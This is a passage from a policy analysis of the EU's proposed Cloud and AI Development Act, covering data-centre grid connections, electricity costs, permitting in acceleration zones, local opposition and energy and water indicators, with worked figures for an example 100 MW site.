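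Two other provisions could affect grid connections. A single information point may help with connection applications, but it could not move a project up the queue or order a grid operator to build. Article 11(2) would require governments to prevent speculative reservation of resources in the zones, which presumably includes electricity, although the article does not name it. This rule could matter because large cloud companies have reserved power without building, and it would give competitors grounds for a complaint. However, it would apply only inside the zones, while a queue usually covers a whole region.

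There is a reasonable case for leaving out a deadline, because a grid operator cannot connect 120 MW to a line without spare capacity, even if the law requires it. A strict limit might lead operators to refuse applications they would otherwise have accepted with a long wait, or to connect data centres before hospitals and housing. It would be more realistic to require operators to give a firm connection date and price within a few months, and to compensate developers if they miss the date. The Commission has not proposed this in Articles 10 to 13.

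### The Grids Package and the queue

The Commission relies instead on its European Grids Package of December 2025, which covers electricity networks in general. By early December 2026, Parliament and the Council had provisionally agreed on the package's two legislative parts.

The deal of 18 November covers permits for grids, renewables, storage and recharging stations. Governments may treat such projects as being of overriding public interest and count an authority's silence as consent at intermediate steps, according to Joule Post's *EU Renewable Energy Permitting Deal Cuts Waits* (2026). EUbusiness also reports a three-month deadline for grid connections, or six months in justified cases, but it lists only solar equipment, storage and recharging stations, not data centres. Parliament and the Council still have to vote on the text. Governments will have 18 months after formal adoption to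 change their national laws, so adoption in spring 2027 would give them until autumn 2028.

Data centres should benefit indirectly, because the power lines they need would get permits sooner. If a line takes ten years and permits account for five or six of them, halving the permit time would cut the total to seven or seven and a half years, which is still much longer than it takes to build a data centre.

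On 2 December the legislators reached the second deal, on cross-border grids, announced in the Council of the EU's *Grids package* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU energy agreement targets grid bottlenecks and resilience upgrades* (2026) explains that the deal changes how the EU selects major projects and how countries share their costs. A stronger link between France and Spain can make electricity cheaper and more reliable, but it does not give a data centre in Frankfurt more capacity at its local substation.

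The package's provisions on the queue itself are only advice. The European Commission's *Guidance on efficient and timely grid connections* (2025) recommends that operators stop serving applicants strictly in order of arrival and instead use a "first-ready, first-served" approach. Applicants would have to show that their project is mature, for example with land and financing in place, and then meet milestones. Those who miss them face penalties, according to the European Hydrogen Observatory's *Grids Package*.

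The July 2026 bill on electricity costs would write this approach into EU law, but as an option. Where grid capacity is scarce, national regulators could deter speculative requests, require projects to be mature and give priority to certain groups of users. The Commission names data centres as one possible group, alongside households, public services, small firms, heavy industry and transport. As BTW Media observes, a data centre with committed customers could get priority over a speculative one but still rank behind a hospital. Because EU law makes national regulators independent, a government that designates a zone could not guarantee it any priority. According to BILL's legislative tracker, *Electricity market* (2026), the bill was still at first reading in mid-November.

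The European Commission found grid-connection queues in at least 16 member states in 2025. In its consultation of grid operators, regulators, governments and others, 66% of respondents agreed that speculative and immature requests were a problem, and 56% that such requests were locking up capacity. Where this is happening, removing such requests gives serious developers an earlier connection date without new cables. But this gain comes only once, and it isn't available where the lines really are full. DSO Entity, which represents distribution companies, says the root cause of the queues is investment that has not adapted to the changing energy system. These companies have an interest in saying so because they earn their income from approved investment, but the seven-to-ten-year waits suggest that they are at least partly right.

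Several countries have already acted ahead of the EU. According to paczyzak's *A quick guide on how to manage data center grid connection queues*, Germany now collects grid-connection applications in fixed rounds and ranks them by how likely the projects are to go ahead, and France has set aside 18 GW of grid capacity for data centres. France's 18 GW is more than the combined IT load of all the commercial data centres that the Commission's consultants counted in the EU in 2025.

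### Flexible connections

A grid may be full for only a few hundred hours a year and have spare capacity the rest of the time. Under a flexible connection agreement, a customer gets power earlier, or more of it, and in return the grid operator may limit the supply when the network is under strain. Since 2024, EU law has required national regulators to set rules for such agreements in areas where capacity is short.

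Suppose the network around the example site can always deliver 80 MW, and can deliver the full 120 MW except during 400 hours a year. With an ordinary connection, the developer would have to accept 80 MW or wait for the reinforcement. With a flexible connection, the site can draw up to 120 MW now but must stay within 80 MW during those hours. If it would otherwise have drawn 120 MW throughout them, it loses 40 MW × 400 hours, or 16 gigawatt-hours (GWh), about 2% of its yearly use. If it would have drawn its average of 84 MW, it loses only 1.6 GWh.

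*Easing Data Centre Integration in Europe* (2026) lists the ways in which an operator can temporarily draw less power from the grid. Some computing can wait a few hours, and some can move to a data centre in a region with more spare power. Cooling can pause briefly while the building warms by a degree or two. Batteries can charge when electricity is plentiful and supply the site when it is scarce. Backup generators can also supply the site, although most burn diesel and can run for only a limited number of hours.

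A data centre's options for coping with power interruptions depend on its business. A company training an AI model can save its progress and pause, but a bank's payment system has to keep running. A colocation operator does not control its tenants' servers, so it would have to rely on batteries or generators. Replacing 40 MW for four hours would require a battery that stores 160 megawatt-hours, which could cover an evening peak but not a cold, windless week. AI developers lose money whenever their expensive chips stand idle, so they will accept interruptions only if these are rare or the connection comes years earlier.

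In recital 38 the Commission asks governments to make flexible connections easier to get, but Articles 10 to 13 do not require them to. The Commission's July bill would require network charges to allow for flexible connections without delaying necessary reinforcements. The condition about delays is sensible because a grid operator that can easily cut customers off has less reason to reinforce its network.

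The Commission also plans a model agreement between data centres and parties in the energy sector. A standard contract could set how much notice a grid operator must give before limiting supply, how many hours a year it may do so and what it pays in return, so that each developer would not have to negotiate these terms separately. It would be most useful to small companies without energy lawyers. The plan accompanies the Commission's 2026 Strategic Roadmap for digitalisation and AI in the energy sector, a policy document rather than a law. The roadmap covers both the use of AI to run grids and the electricity that AI consumes.

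### Power purchase agreements and the price of electricity

A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract in which a customer buys electricity from a particular producer, often a wind or solar farm, at an agreed price. The developer can use the contract to get a bank loan, and the data centre knows what it will pay for that electricity for ten or fifteen years. To match the example site's yearly use of 736 GWh, an onshore wind farm with an average output of 30% of its maximum would need about 280 MW of turbines. A solar farm with an average output of 12% would need about 700 MW of panels.

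The wind farm's output matches the data centre's consumption only over the year as a whole. On a still night the data centre draws power from whatever plants are running, so it needs the same 120 MW connection as before. A power purchase agreement therefore helps with price and emissions but doesn't relieve a congested grid unless the wind farm and the data centre share a site. The European Commission wants governments to remove unjustified barriers and charges that hold back such contracts, but again this appears in recital 38, not in Articles 10 to 13.

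Electricity makes up 40% to 50% of a data centre's running costs. The European Commission puts the average industrial price in 2025 at 19 cents per kilowatt-hour in the EU, 9 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Finland and almost 30 cents in Ireland. The example site would therefore pay €140 million a year at the EU average, €66 million in the United States, €74 million in Finland and €218 million in Ireland. The real differences are probably smaller, because the European prices are for firms that use up to about 2,000 megawatt-hours a year. The example site uses 370 times as much, and users that large normally pay less per kilowatt-hour.

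These figures also bear on the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's question about what is holding investors back. Companies still want to build in Dublin and Frankfurt despite high prices and long waits, so price can't be the only obstacle. But at the German price of 27.5 cents, electricity for the example site would cost about €128 million a year more than in Finland, and even the fastest permitting would not make up for that if a company is free to choose between the two countries.

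### How much electricity a tripled fleet would use

The example site's 0.74 TWh a year is as much as 210,000 households use, at 3,500 kilowatt-hours each. Multiplying IT load, average use, PUE and the 8,760 hours in a year gives the consumption of the EU's whole fleet in the same way, but the result depends heavily on how hard the equipment works:

| Fleet | IT load | Average use | PUE | TWh a year |
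| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025, like the example site | 12.4 GW | 70% | 1.2 | 91 |
| 2025, less busy | 12.4 GW | 40% | 1.4 | 61 |
| Tripled, less busy | 37.3 GW | 40% | 1.4 | 183 |
| Tripled, like the example site | 37.3 GW | 70% | 1.2 | 274 |
| Tripled, mostly busy AI chips | 37.3 GW | 85% | 1.2 | 333 |

The second row is close to the International Energy Agency's estimate for all of Europe in 2024, a little over 60 TWh, so today's average data centre is probably less busy and less efficient than the example. If new sites resembled the old ones, a tripled fleet would use about 183 TWh, or nearly 7% of the roughly 2,700 TWh the EU generates each year. If all sites ran like the example, the share would be about 10%. Most of the expected growth is in AI, and AI training keeps chips busier than office software does, so the actual share may well fall between these two figures.

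Published projections for 2030 are lower. The Agency's forecast comes to a little over 105 TWh for Europe. The European Commission cites growth of 13% a year between 2023 and 2030, twice the rate of the previous five years. That rate, applied to the Agency's 2024 figure, gives about 125 TWh in 2030. Part of the difference arises because the Commission's consultants expect the fleet to triple after 2030, in 2031 with the Act and in 2034 without it. If consumption kept growing at 13% a year, it would reach 183 TWh in 2033. The lower projections are consistent with a tripled fleet only if the new data centres are lightly used.

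Peak demand matters more to grid operators than annual consumption. Tripling data-centre capacity would add almost 25 GW of IT load, which would require about 30 GW of new connections at a PUE of 1.2. Operators have to build for the full 30 GW even if the servers run at 40% on average, unless customers have agreed to limits. The EU could probably generate the extra electricity, since demand would grow gradually and wind and solar farms are quick to build, but delivering it to a few crowded places would be harder.

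### Ireland and the Netherlands

Data centres used 5% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015 and 22% in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office. Most of them are around Dublin. In November 2021 the Irish energy regulator told grid operators to judge new applications by location, whether the site could generate its own power, and whether it could reduce its use on request. EirGrid, which runs the transmission network, then in effect stopped offering connections for new data centres in the Dublin area and indicated that this would last until about 2028.

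The regulator replaced the freeze with conditions in December 2025. A new data centre must now provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches its requested capacity and participates in the electricity market. After a six-year transition, it must also cover 80% of its yearly use with new renewable electricity from Ireland. The example site would need 120 MW of generation or storage and about 590 GWh of renewable electricity a year. These conditions protect other customers in a shortage, but they are expensive to meet, and a company that uses gas turbines to meet the first one adds to the country's emissions.

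The shortage affects nearly everybody in the Netherlands, where more than 10,000 businesses were waiting for a new or larger grid connection in 2025. In 2019 Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer stopped approving new data centres for about a year, originally because of demand for land as well as power. Since 2024 the national government has barred data centres that cover more than 10 hectares and need at least 70 MW, except in parts of two northern municipalities. The example site would be illegal in most of the country if it covered more than 10 hectares.

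Since 2024 the Dutch regulator has also allowed grid operators to move some applicants up the queue. Projects that relieve congestion come first, followed by security and emergency services, then basic needs such as housing and schools. Data centres have no category of their own, but one with a large battery might qualify as a project that relieves congestion. TenneT, the transmission operator, sells a cheaper contract that guarantees power for 85% of the hours in a year. The remaining 15% is about 1,300 hours, more than three times as many as in the flexible example above, and few data centres could go without guaranteed power for that long unless they had generators.

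Ireland and the Netherlands both moved from refusing data centres to accepting them on conditions, which they set after their grids had filled up. An analysis under Article 10(2) in 2015 might have given EirGrid a useful warning, but the Irish government would still have had to decide how to respond. The two countries have chosen quite different rules, and Articles 10 to 13 would let them keep those rules, even though the Commission argues that such differences between member states are a reason for the Act.

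### Would households pay more?

*The EU is asking households to cut electricity use during peak hours*, an article on the technology news site The Next Web, describes the idea that AI could push up household bills as politically sensitive. Critics of data centres say that families will pay for power lines they do not need. The industry answers that large customers share the cost of the network, and that those that can adjust their demand make it cheaper to run. Either side can be right, depending on how much a data centre adds to the network's costs and how much it pays.

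Suppose a network costs €1 billion a year and delivers 20 TWh, so customers pay an average of €50 per megawatt-hour. New data centres then add 2 TWh of demand. If connecting them raises yearly costs by €50 million, the average charge falls to €47.70 and all customers benefit. If it raises them by €150 million, the charge rises to €52.30. The charge stays at €50 if the added cost is €100 million, which is what the data centres would pay at the old charge. A site beside a substation with spare capacity is likely to add less to costs than it pays, and one that needs a new high-voltage route into a crowded city is likely to add more.

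Network charges make up 24% to 29% of an average household bill, according to the European Commission, so a 10% rise in these charges would add 2% to 3% to the bill. The Commission also cites estimates that total grid costs could be up to 60% higher in 2050 than in 2022. BTW Media rightly warns against blaming data centres for this increase, because the figure covers the whole network, including the cost of connecting wind farms, electric cars and heat pumps.

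Data centres can also raise the price of the electricity itself. In hours when their extra demand brings more expensive plants into use, usually gas-fired ones, every buyer in the market pays more. New wind and solar farms financed by power purchase agreements push prices down, but not necessarily in the same hours. The effect of data centres on prices is probably largest in a small market such as Ireland, where they are a large part of demand and links to other countries are limited.

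The industry's claim about flexibility is sound in principle. A data centre that reduces its use in the 400 worst hours of the year avoids most of the reinforcement that its peak would otherwise require, and it still pays for the network in the other 8,360. The European Commission reports that Slovenia reduced its peak load by more than 2.4% after reforming its network charges in 2024, which is some evidence that customers respond to the right prices. But that result covers all kinds of customers, so it does not show that data centres, which have expensive chips and users who expect quick responses, would do the same. Most existing sites also have contracts that do not require them to reduce their use.

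Under the July bill, regulators could set a higher or lower network charge for data centres if they can show that the way data centres use power adds proportionally more or less to network costs. Charges would also have to vary by location and time of use. If Parliament and the Council keep these provisions and regulators apply them strictly, an inflexible data centre in a city with a congested grid would pay most of the cost it causes. The Cloud and AI Development Act itself would not require data centres in acceleration zones to be flexible or to pay for the lines built for them. Protecting households from these costs would therefore depend on the July bill, which may pass later than the Act or not at all, and on how 27 national regulators apply it.

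## Getting permits within twelve months

A large data centre needs approvals from planning, environmental and water authorities, and often from several others. Getting them often takes more than 48 months, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Special Compute Zones FAQ*. The think tank wants the EU to create zones with a 180-day process, so it has a reason to stress the slow cases. Waiting times also vary a lot between countries and even between towns. The Commission proposes a 12-month limit, but only inside acceleration zones.

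The European Commission blames the delays on national and local authorities that apply separate rules and do not coordinate. Developers often have to supply the same information several times. Many planning codes do not mention data centres, so a town may have to rezone the land first. EU law does not require data centres to undergo an environmental impact assessment, a study of a project's likely effects that the public can comment on before the authority decides. Most countries still require some environmental review, from a short check to a full assessment.

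| Country | Permitting today |
| --- | --- |
| Germany | National law adds duties on renewable energy and waste heat, but authorities can handle several permits in parallel |
| Netherlands | Stricter rules around Amsterdam than elsewhere |
| Poland | Different permits for different types of data centre |
| Bulgaria | No suitable zoning category for data centres |
| France | The state picks suitable areas in advance |
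| Spain | Some regions give projects a special status for their economic importance |
| Finland | The government steers data centres to existing industrial areas |
| Denmark | Transparent planning procedures |

Appeals and lawsuits, as well as slow first decisions, can delay data centres. Galway County Council approved Apple's plan for an €850 million data centre at Athenry, in the west of Ireland, in September 2015, a few months after Apple applied. The national planning board confirmed the approval in August 2016, but objectors then went to court, and Apple gave up in May 2018. The council would have easily met a 12-month limit, but the appeal and lawsuits took more than two and a half years.

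### What a developer would do in a zone

If the developer of the example site, with 100 MW of IT load on former industrial land, chose a plot in an acceleration zone, Article 12 would let it ask a single information point for help with every authorisation, from the first plans onwards. A government could set up a new office for this or use the one that already handles permits for broadband networks. Using the existing office would be quicker, and it would already have an online system and a way of settling disputes, but its staff would know less about data-centre issues such as cooling water than about broadband infrastructure.

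Developers would be entitled to help from the office, but the proposal leaves open what form it takes. The office's role "may include" coordinating and monitoring the procedures for building permits, environmental assessments, water use and grid connections. It would have no power to issue permits or overrule a slow authority. It could still save a small company a lot of time by telling it which permits it needs and in what order, and under Article 12 the offices should pay particular attention to such companies.

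The aggregated baseline permit should save more time. Today, each developer applies separately, and the authorities study the same roads, wildlife and groundwater again for each application. Under Article 13, the government would carry out the environmental assessments and planning procedures once for the whole zone, then issue one permit for deploying data centres there. A developer would need additional permits only for activities that the baseline permit does not cover.

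How much work remains for the developer depends on the term "installation-specific permits", which Article 13 excludes from the baseline permit and Article 2 does not define. For the example site, the approvals would probably divide like this:

| Approval | Who would obtain it, and when |
| --- | --- |
| Use of the land for data centres | Government, in advance |
| Environmental assessment of the zone | Government, in advance |
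| Shared roads and drainage | Government, in advance |
| Water abstraction and wastewater | Unclear |
| Design of the building | Probably the developer |
| Emissions from backup generators | The developer |
| Grid connection | The developer, if recital 41 settles the matter |

The generators are one example of what a baseline permit cannot easily cover. To keep the whole site running in a blackout, they would have to supply 120 MW of electricity, which at 40% efficiency means burning fuel at a rate of 300 MW. EU law on industrial emissions requires a permit for combustion plants of 50 MW or more, which it calls "installations". A developer could therefore argue that Article 13 excludes only this kind of permit and that the baseline permit should cover everything else. An authority could reply that any permit that depends on a particular building's design is specific to an installation. On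 that reading, the baseline permit would be little more than a zoning decision with an environmental study.

Even a generous baseline permit would rest on assumptions, because the government would write it before knowing who would build there. Officials would have to assume a maximum building height, a number of generators and an amount of cooling water. If they assume too little, the first large project will need extra permits, but if they assume the worst case for everything, the assessed effects may be so large that the zone fails the assessment. AI equipment also changes quickly, so a permit drafted for air-cooled servers may not suit liquid-cooled chips five years later. Article 13 contains no rule on how long a baseline permit lasts or how to update it.

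### When the twelve months would start and end

The 12-month limit applies to the "permit-granting procedure" and starts when the developer has submitted a "comprehensive application". The Commission defines neither term in Article 2 and does not say who decides whether an application is comprehensive. The authority that receives the application will probably decide, and an authority under pressure can delay the start of the 12 months by finding something missing. If it asks for more information three times and each answer takes two months, it can issue a decision 18 months after the developer first applied and still meet the limit.

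Authorities do need some protection from incomplete applications. If a developer could start the time limit with only a site plan and a covering letter, the authority would have to either refuse the application or approve a project it did not understand. The EU's Net-Zero Industry Act of 2024 has a workable compromise for factories that make clean-energy equipment. It gives the authority 45 days to confirm that an application is complete or list what is missing. Parliament and the Council could add the same rule to Article 13 in a sentence or two.

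It is also unclear whether the 12-month permit-granting procedure includes appeals. In Ireland, anyone who took part in the planning process can appeal to the national planning board, which then decides the case afresh. If the procedure includes this appeal, the council and the board would both have to finish within the same 12 months. If it does not, Ireland could comply with the Act and still take as long as it did with Apple, even before any court became involved.

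Article 13 sets no penalty for missing the limit, and the developer would not receive the permit automatically. The developer could ask a national court to order a decision, or complain to the Commission, which could bring a case against the member state. Such a case usually takes years, so it would help later applicants more than the one who complained. Most developers would also hesitate to sue an authority whose goodwill they need for the next permit. The limit would probably work best as a target that ministers and newspapers can check. They could do so only if someone published the actual permitting times, which Articles 12 and 13 do not require.

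Governments would have six months to designate their zones, but no deadline for completing the assessments or issuing the baseline permit. Until that permit was in place, authorities would have to examine each project from scratch and still meet the 12-month limit.

The Act would set no time limit for permits outside the zones. The Commission aims for permits to take less than 18 months throughout the EU by 2030, but Articles 10 to 13 do not require governments to meet this goal for data centres outside a zone. By contrast, EU law on renewable energy has since 2023 set a limit of 12 months for most onshore projects in special acceleration areas and two years for those elsewhere. A similar second limit in the Act would help developers who have good reasons to build outside a zone, for example next to a university or a factory that can use the waste heat. It would also weaken the incentive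 to use the zones, which is presumably one reason the Commission left it out.

### The separate bill on environmental assessments

Article 13 also relies on a regulation that has not yet been adopted, COM(2025) 984, which the Commission proposed on 10 December 2025 to speed up environmental assessments. Much of it would apply to all kinds of project. According to the European Parliament's *Speeding-up environmental assessments (Omnibus VIII on environmental legislation)*, each country would have environmental contact points, whose tasks would include telling developers when their application counts as complete. Authorities would combine overlapping assessments into one procedure and keep to maximum time limits.

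The contact points could settle the argument about comprehensive applications only for the environmental documents. They would also leave the developer with two offices, each meant to be a single point of contact, one for the environmental assessments and one for the project as a whole. A government could avoid the confusion by putting both in the same building with the same staff, but neither bill requires this.

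The most disputed part of the bill would give strategic projects extra privileges. Under Article 13, every data centre in an acceleration zone would count as strategic for these privileges, even if the European Commission had not designated it under Article 14. The Commission's *Toolbox for strategic sectors or categories* (2025) contains three privileges.

The first concerns nature protection. EU law forbids a project that would seriously harm a protected habitat unless there is no alternative, the developer compensates for the damage, and the project serves an overriding public interest. A strategic project would automatically count as in the public interest, and an authority could treat that interest as overriding. The other two conditions would still apply. This could matter for a zone next to a wetland, but would hardly matter for the example site, because old factory sites have few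 protected species.

The second privilege is tacit approval, which means that an intermediate step, such as an opinion from the water agency, would count as approved if the authority missed its deadline. The final decision would still have to be explicit, and tacit approval would not apply if the project requires an environmental impact assessment or if national law does not recognise the principle. Many countries require an assessment for large data centres, so the rule would often not help the projects with the most paperwork. It might help them if the assessment for the baseline permit made a separate one for each building unnecessary, but the Commission has not written that into Article 13.

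Third, courts would have to handle lawsuits about strategic projects under the fastest procedure available in national law. A country without a fast procedure would not have to create one.

Together the three would do less for an ordinary data centre on industrial land than either side in the debate tends to assume. The political debate has still been fierce. In June 2026 the bill's rapporteur in Parliament, the Swedish liberal Emma Wiesner, proposed deleting the toolbox. According to Changeur's *MEPS seek to improve proposal on assessments required for granting permits*, she argued that "strategic" has no established legal meaning and that a two-tier system would be unfair to other projects, and she wanted faster assessments for all. The Commission's representative replied that giving all projects the same acceleration was unrealistic and would hold back the truly strategic ones.

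Both have a point. A law that calls some files urgent does not give a planning office more specialists, so prioritising data centres makes other applicants wait longer. If every file is urgent, though, the specialists will go back to working through them in order. The Commission's answer would be more convincing if "strategic" covered only a few data centres, but under Article 13 it covers all those in the zones, including one that mostly serves video games.

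Wiesner also proposed replacing fixed EU time limits with a timetable for each project, which the authority would announce at the start. This would suit complicated sites better than a single limit. Developers could plan around a realistic date, and the authority would find it harder to blame the EU for a deadline the authority itself had set.

Parliament adopted its position on 25 November 2026 by 367 votes to 268, according to dpa-AFX's *EU-Parlament befürwortet Lockerung von Umweltvorgaben* (2026) ("European Parliament backs loosening of environmental rules"). The centre-right European People's Party won with the votes of three groups to its right, according to Votemap's *Speeding up environmental impact assessments*. The Socialists and Democrats voted against because right-wing groups had added a demand to revise the EU's two main nature laws, on birds and on habitats. ESG Post's *EU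 Council backs regulatory shake-up to slash environmental red tape* reports that the Council had separated the bill from the rest of an environmental package earlier in the year. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text.

The Socialists' vote does not mean that they reject faster permits. Euronews (2026) reported in May that Niels Fuglsang, the Danish Socialist in charge of Parliament's work on energy permits, supported both tacit approval and wider use of overriding public interest for renewables. His group may find faster permits harder to support for data centres than for wind farms. The Commission argues in recital 41 that data centres help the EU reach its climate goals because they make smarter grids and transport systems possible. Some do, but many do not, and the argument does not distinguish between them.

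If the toolbox is removed from the environmental bill, the first paragraph of Article 13 will refer to something that does not exist. The baseline permit, the information points and the 12-month limit would remain, because they do not depend on the toolbox. Parliament and the Council could also write the three privileges directly into the Cloud and AI Development Act, but they would then have to repeat the same argument.

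### The example site inside and outside a zone

How much time a zone saves depends on what else the developer is waiting for. Suppose it starts work in January 2029, immediately requests a grid connection, and needs six months to prepare a comprehensive application and 30 months to build. Suppose also that the baseline permit is ready and that nobody starts building before any lawsuit is over. The site opens when it has both a finished building and power:

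| Case | Permits | Building finished | Opens if power comes after 4 years | Opens if power comes after 8 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In a zone, 12-month decision | July 2030 | January 2033 | January 2033 | January 2037 |
| In a zone, then an 18-month lawsuit | January 2032 | July 2034 | July 2034 | January 2037 |
| Outside, 24-month decision | July 2031 | January 2034 | January 2034 | January 2037 |
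| Outside, 48-month decision | July 2033 | January 2036 | January 2036 | January 2037 |

In Italy or Spain, where the wait for power is typically four years, the zone would bring the opening forward by one to three years. It would not change the opening date where the wait is eight years, as in Frankfurt or Dublin. The developer could get its permit in 2030 but would have good reason to leave the plot empty until about 2034. The exception is an old factory site with a usable grid connection, where the first part of the data centre could open as soon as the building was ready.

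The Commission's 12-month limit would therefore help most in countries with spare grid capacity and slow planning offices, and least in the big hubs, where the shortage of data-centre space is worst. The table also shows how much opponents can affect the timetable. An 18-month lawsuit would make the site in the zone slower than a site outside it that got an ordinary two-year decision and faced no lawsuit.

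### Local opposition

In the first three months of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects in the United States, worth about $130 billion, according to AI Policy Bulletin (2026). A July 2025 executive order had made permitting easier by creating national fast-track procedures, lowering environmental protections and opening federal land to data centres. But towns and counties control most zoning, and the order did nothing to gain their support.

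Europe has had protests too, such as the march in Dublin in early November 2026. That month, Salvatore d'Ambrosio argued in AI Policy Bulletin that Parliament and the Council should amend the Act to give towns a say, a share of the benefits and commitments they can enforce. Without these, d'Ambrosio warns, Europe could face an American-style backlash as it builds data centres.

The Act would give local residents few rights. Governments would have to involve local authorities in designating a zone, but those authorities could not veto it, and the provision does not mention residents. The single information points could inform the public, with the stated aim of "increasing public acceptance of the data centre project". Article 13 would also give data centres the highest national status available in planning law, and in some countries a national body handles projects with such a status instead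 of the town council.

Residents would keep their rights under other laws. A government normally has to consult the public when it assesses the environmental effects of a zone, and so does an authority when it issues an emissions permit for large generators. But the baseline permit would move most of the consultation to before anyone knows which company will build there. That is the right time to ask whether residents want data centres at all, because the government can still choose another place. However, few people attend a meeting about a zone on a map. They come when a company shows them a drawing of a 25-metre wall behind their gardens, and by then the baseline permit may have settled the most important questions.

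The baseline permit would also make many projects depend on the outcome of one court case. Every later project in the zone gains certainty if nobody challenges the permit in time, but they all lose their legal basis if a court annuls it. In 2019, the highest administrative court in the Netherlands struck down a national programme that had assessed nitrogen pollution in advance for many projects at once. The judgment held up about 18,000 construction projects. A government that rushes the assessment of a zone to please investors could leave those investors worse off than if each had applied separately.

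Environmental groups make a similar argument about the toolbox. ECOS's *Better, faster, stronger* (2026), a paper on mining and raw materials, predicts that the toolbox would create "more permit fragility than certainty" and supports deleting it. ECOS's opposition is expected, since it campaigns for strong environmental law, but developers should still take the warning seriously. A bank about to lend several hundred million euros cares more about whether a permit will survive in court than about how soon it arrives.

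The environmental bill addresses late lawsuits. The law firm McCann FitzGerald explains in *The EU’s proposal on accelerating environmental assessments* that member states could stop people from raising arguments in court that they had not raised while the authority was deciding, as long as the necessary information was available in time. This would be a significant change, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2015 that a similar German rule breached EU law. It is fair to expect objectors to speak up early, but it would be much less fair to block a family's objection to forty diesel generators next door because it had said nothing about the zone five years before it learned of them. Whether that happens would depend on how strictly judges apply the condition about available information.

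Developers can fairly argue that local consent does not always prevent litigation. In Athenry, many residents wanted Apple's data centre and marched in support of it, but a few objectors kept the project in court until the company left. More meetings or a bigger community fund would probably not have changed that. Operators also point to the cost of delay, and most of those who answered the Commission's consultation complained of slow permitting. They see time limits and fast courts as the obvious remedy. But McCann FitzGerald, whose clients welcome the new time limits, doubts that they will shorten whole projects by much.

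Both remedies are useful because they deal with different opponents. A faster court helps against a few determined objectors with a weak case, but not against a town council that refuses to rezone land or stops approving data centres altogether, as Amsterdam's did in 2019. Councils answer to voters, who are more likely to accept a data centre if they benefit from it, but a finished data centre employs few people for its size.

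Payments to the town could be small relative to the operator's costs. German law lets wind farm operators offer nearby municipalities up to 0.2 cents for each kilowatt-hour they produce. If the example site paid the full 0.2 cents on the 736 GWh it uses each year, the town would receive about €1.5 million annually, roughly 1% of what the site would spend on electricity at the average EU price. A small town could run a library and a swimming pool with that money, but the sum might not persuade a wealthy suburb of Frankfurt.

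The Act would neither require such payments nor prevent a government from asking for them. The baseline permit is a legal document with conditions, so it would be a convenient place for the promises that d'Ambrosio wants towns to be able to enforce, such as a noise limit at the nearest house, fixed hours for testing the generators, or a pipe that carries waste heat to the local swimming pool. Developers would then know what building in the zone would require before they bought land there, and a new owner could not quietly drop the previous owner's commitments.

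## Setting energy, water and emissions requirements

A government that designates an acceleration zone could limit how much energy and water the data centres there use. Article 11(1) prescribes the indicators for such limits, but each government would decide whether to set any and how strict to make them. Efficiency in the zones may therefore depend more on two measures outside the Act: an EU label for data centres, which the Commission adopted in September 2026, and minimum standards, which it plans to propose in 2027.

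### A common measure without a minimum

A government that sets sustainability requirements for data centres in a zone would have to use the indicators in points (a) to (n) of Annex II to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024). This regulation lists the figures that operators must report to an EU database each year and explains how to measure them. If Spain and Finland both used these indicators, a company building in both countries could calculate its energy efficiency the same way in each.

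Article 11(1) would set no minimum standard. A government could cap PUE at 1.15 or at 1.8 and still comply. It could also set no requirements at all, because the duty applies only "when setting" them. The European Commission says in recital 39 that it wants consistent environmental standards, but the article would make only the measurements consistent.

National laws can go much further. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, as passed in 2023, requires data centres that open from July 2026 to reach a PUE of 1.2 within two years and to reuse at least 10% of their energy. The two years give operators time to fill a new data centre, since a half-empty one still runs much of its cooling and power equipment and so usually has a poor PUE.

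The cut-off at point (n) could prevent governments from requiring renewable electricity in a zone, because the four indicators for renewable energy are points (o) to (r). A strict reading would allow only the indicators up to point (n), while a looser reading would require those but let governments add others. Recital 39 mentions no cut-off, which favours the looser reading. A developer in an Irish zone would have reason to argue for the strict reading, to avoid Ireland's renewable-electricity requirement. Parliament and the Council could settle the question by changing "(n)" to "(r)".

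The proposal sets somewhat firmer rules on where zones go. Under Article 10, governments would have to consider whether nearby buildings could use the waste heat, whether the site can cope with climate change, and whether they could reuse industrial land. If a zone's plan needs an environmental assessment, the assessment would also cover affected rivers, lakes and groundwater. A zone in a dry valley might fail that assessment, regardless of what the government had decided under Article 11(1).

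### The indicators at the example site

Four ratios combine the most important figures. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the water that enters a data centre for each kilowatt-hour its computing equipment uses. The energy reuse factor is the share of a site's energy that somebody uses again as heat, and the renewable energy factor is the share that comes from renewable sources. The water, heat and renewable figures below are invented:

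| Ratio | Points in Annex II | Example site | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PUE | (d) ÷ (e) | 736 GWh ÷ 613 GWh | 1.2 |
| WUE | (h) ÷ (e) | 613 million litres ÷ 613 GWh | 1.0 litre per kWh |
| Energy reuse factor | (j) ÷ (d) | 74 GWh ÷ 736 GWh | 10% |
| Renewable energy factor | (o) ÷ (d) | 368 GWh ÷ 736 GWh | 50% |

The site's 613 million litres a year are about what 13,000 people use at home, at 125 litres a day each. Many data centres use water because evaporation cools a building with very little electricity. If the operator switched to dry cooling, and WUE fell to 0.1 while PUE rose to 1.3, the site would save 552 million litres a year but use another 61 GWh of electricity. At the average EU industrial price, that electricity would cost almost €12 million, or over €20 per cubic metre of water saved, which is several times what households usually pay for tap water. The switch could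 still be right in a region that runs short of water every summer, but it would make little sense beside a large Finnish lake.

The 74 GWh of reused heat would warm about 6,000 homes, at 12,000 kilowatt-hours each. The heat usually leaves the servers at around 30°C, but most district heating networks need 60°C or more. A heat pump can raise the temperature, using roughly one unit of electricity for every three units of waste heat. EU law already requires data centres above 1 MW to use their waste heat unless they can show that this is not technically or economically feasible, which many can because they are far from any heat network.

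Annex II contains no indicator for carbon dioxide. Operators report the energy from backup generators and the types of refrigerant in their cooling equipment, some of which are powerful greenhouse gases when they leak. Most of a site's emissions come from power stations elsewhere. At the European Commission's figure of 0.25 kilograms per kilowatt-hour for today's EU grid, the example site's electricity use would cause about 184,000 tonnes of emissions a year. The indicators also leave out emissions from making the concrete, steel and servers, which would add to that total.

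### What operators have reported so far

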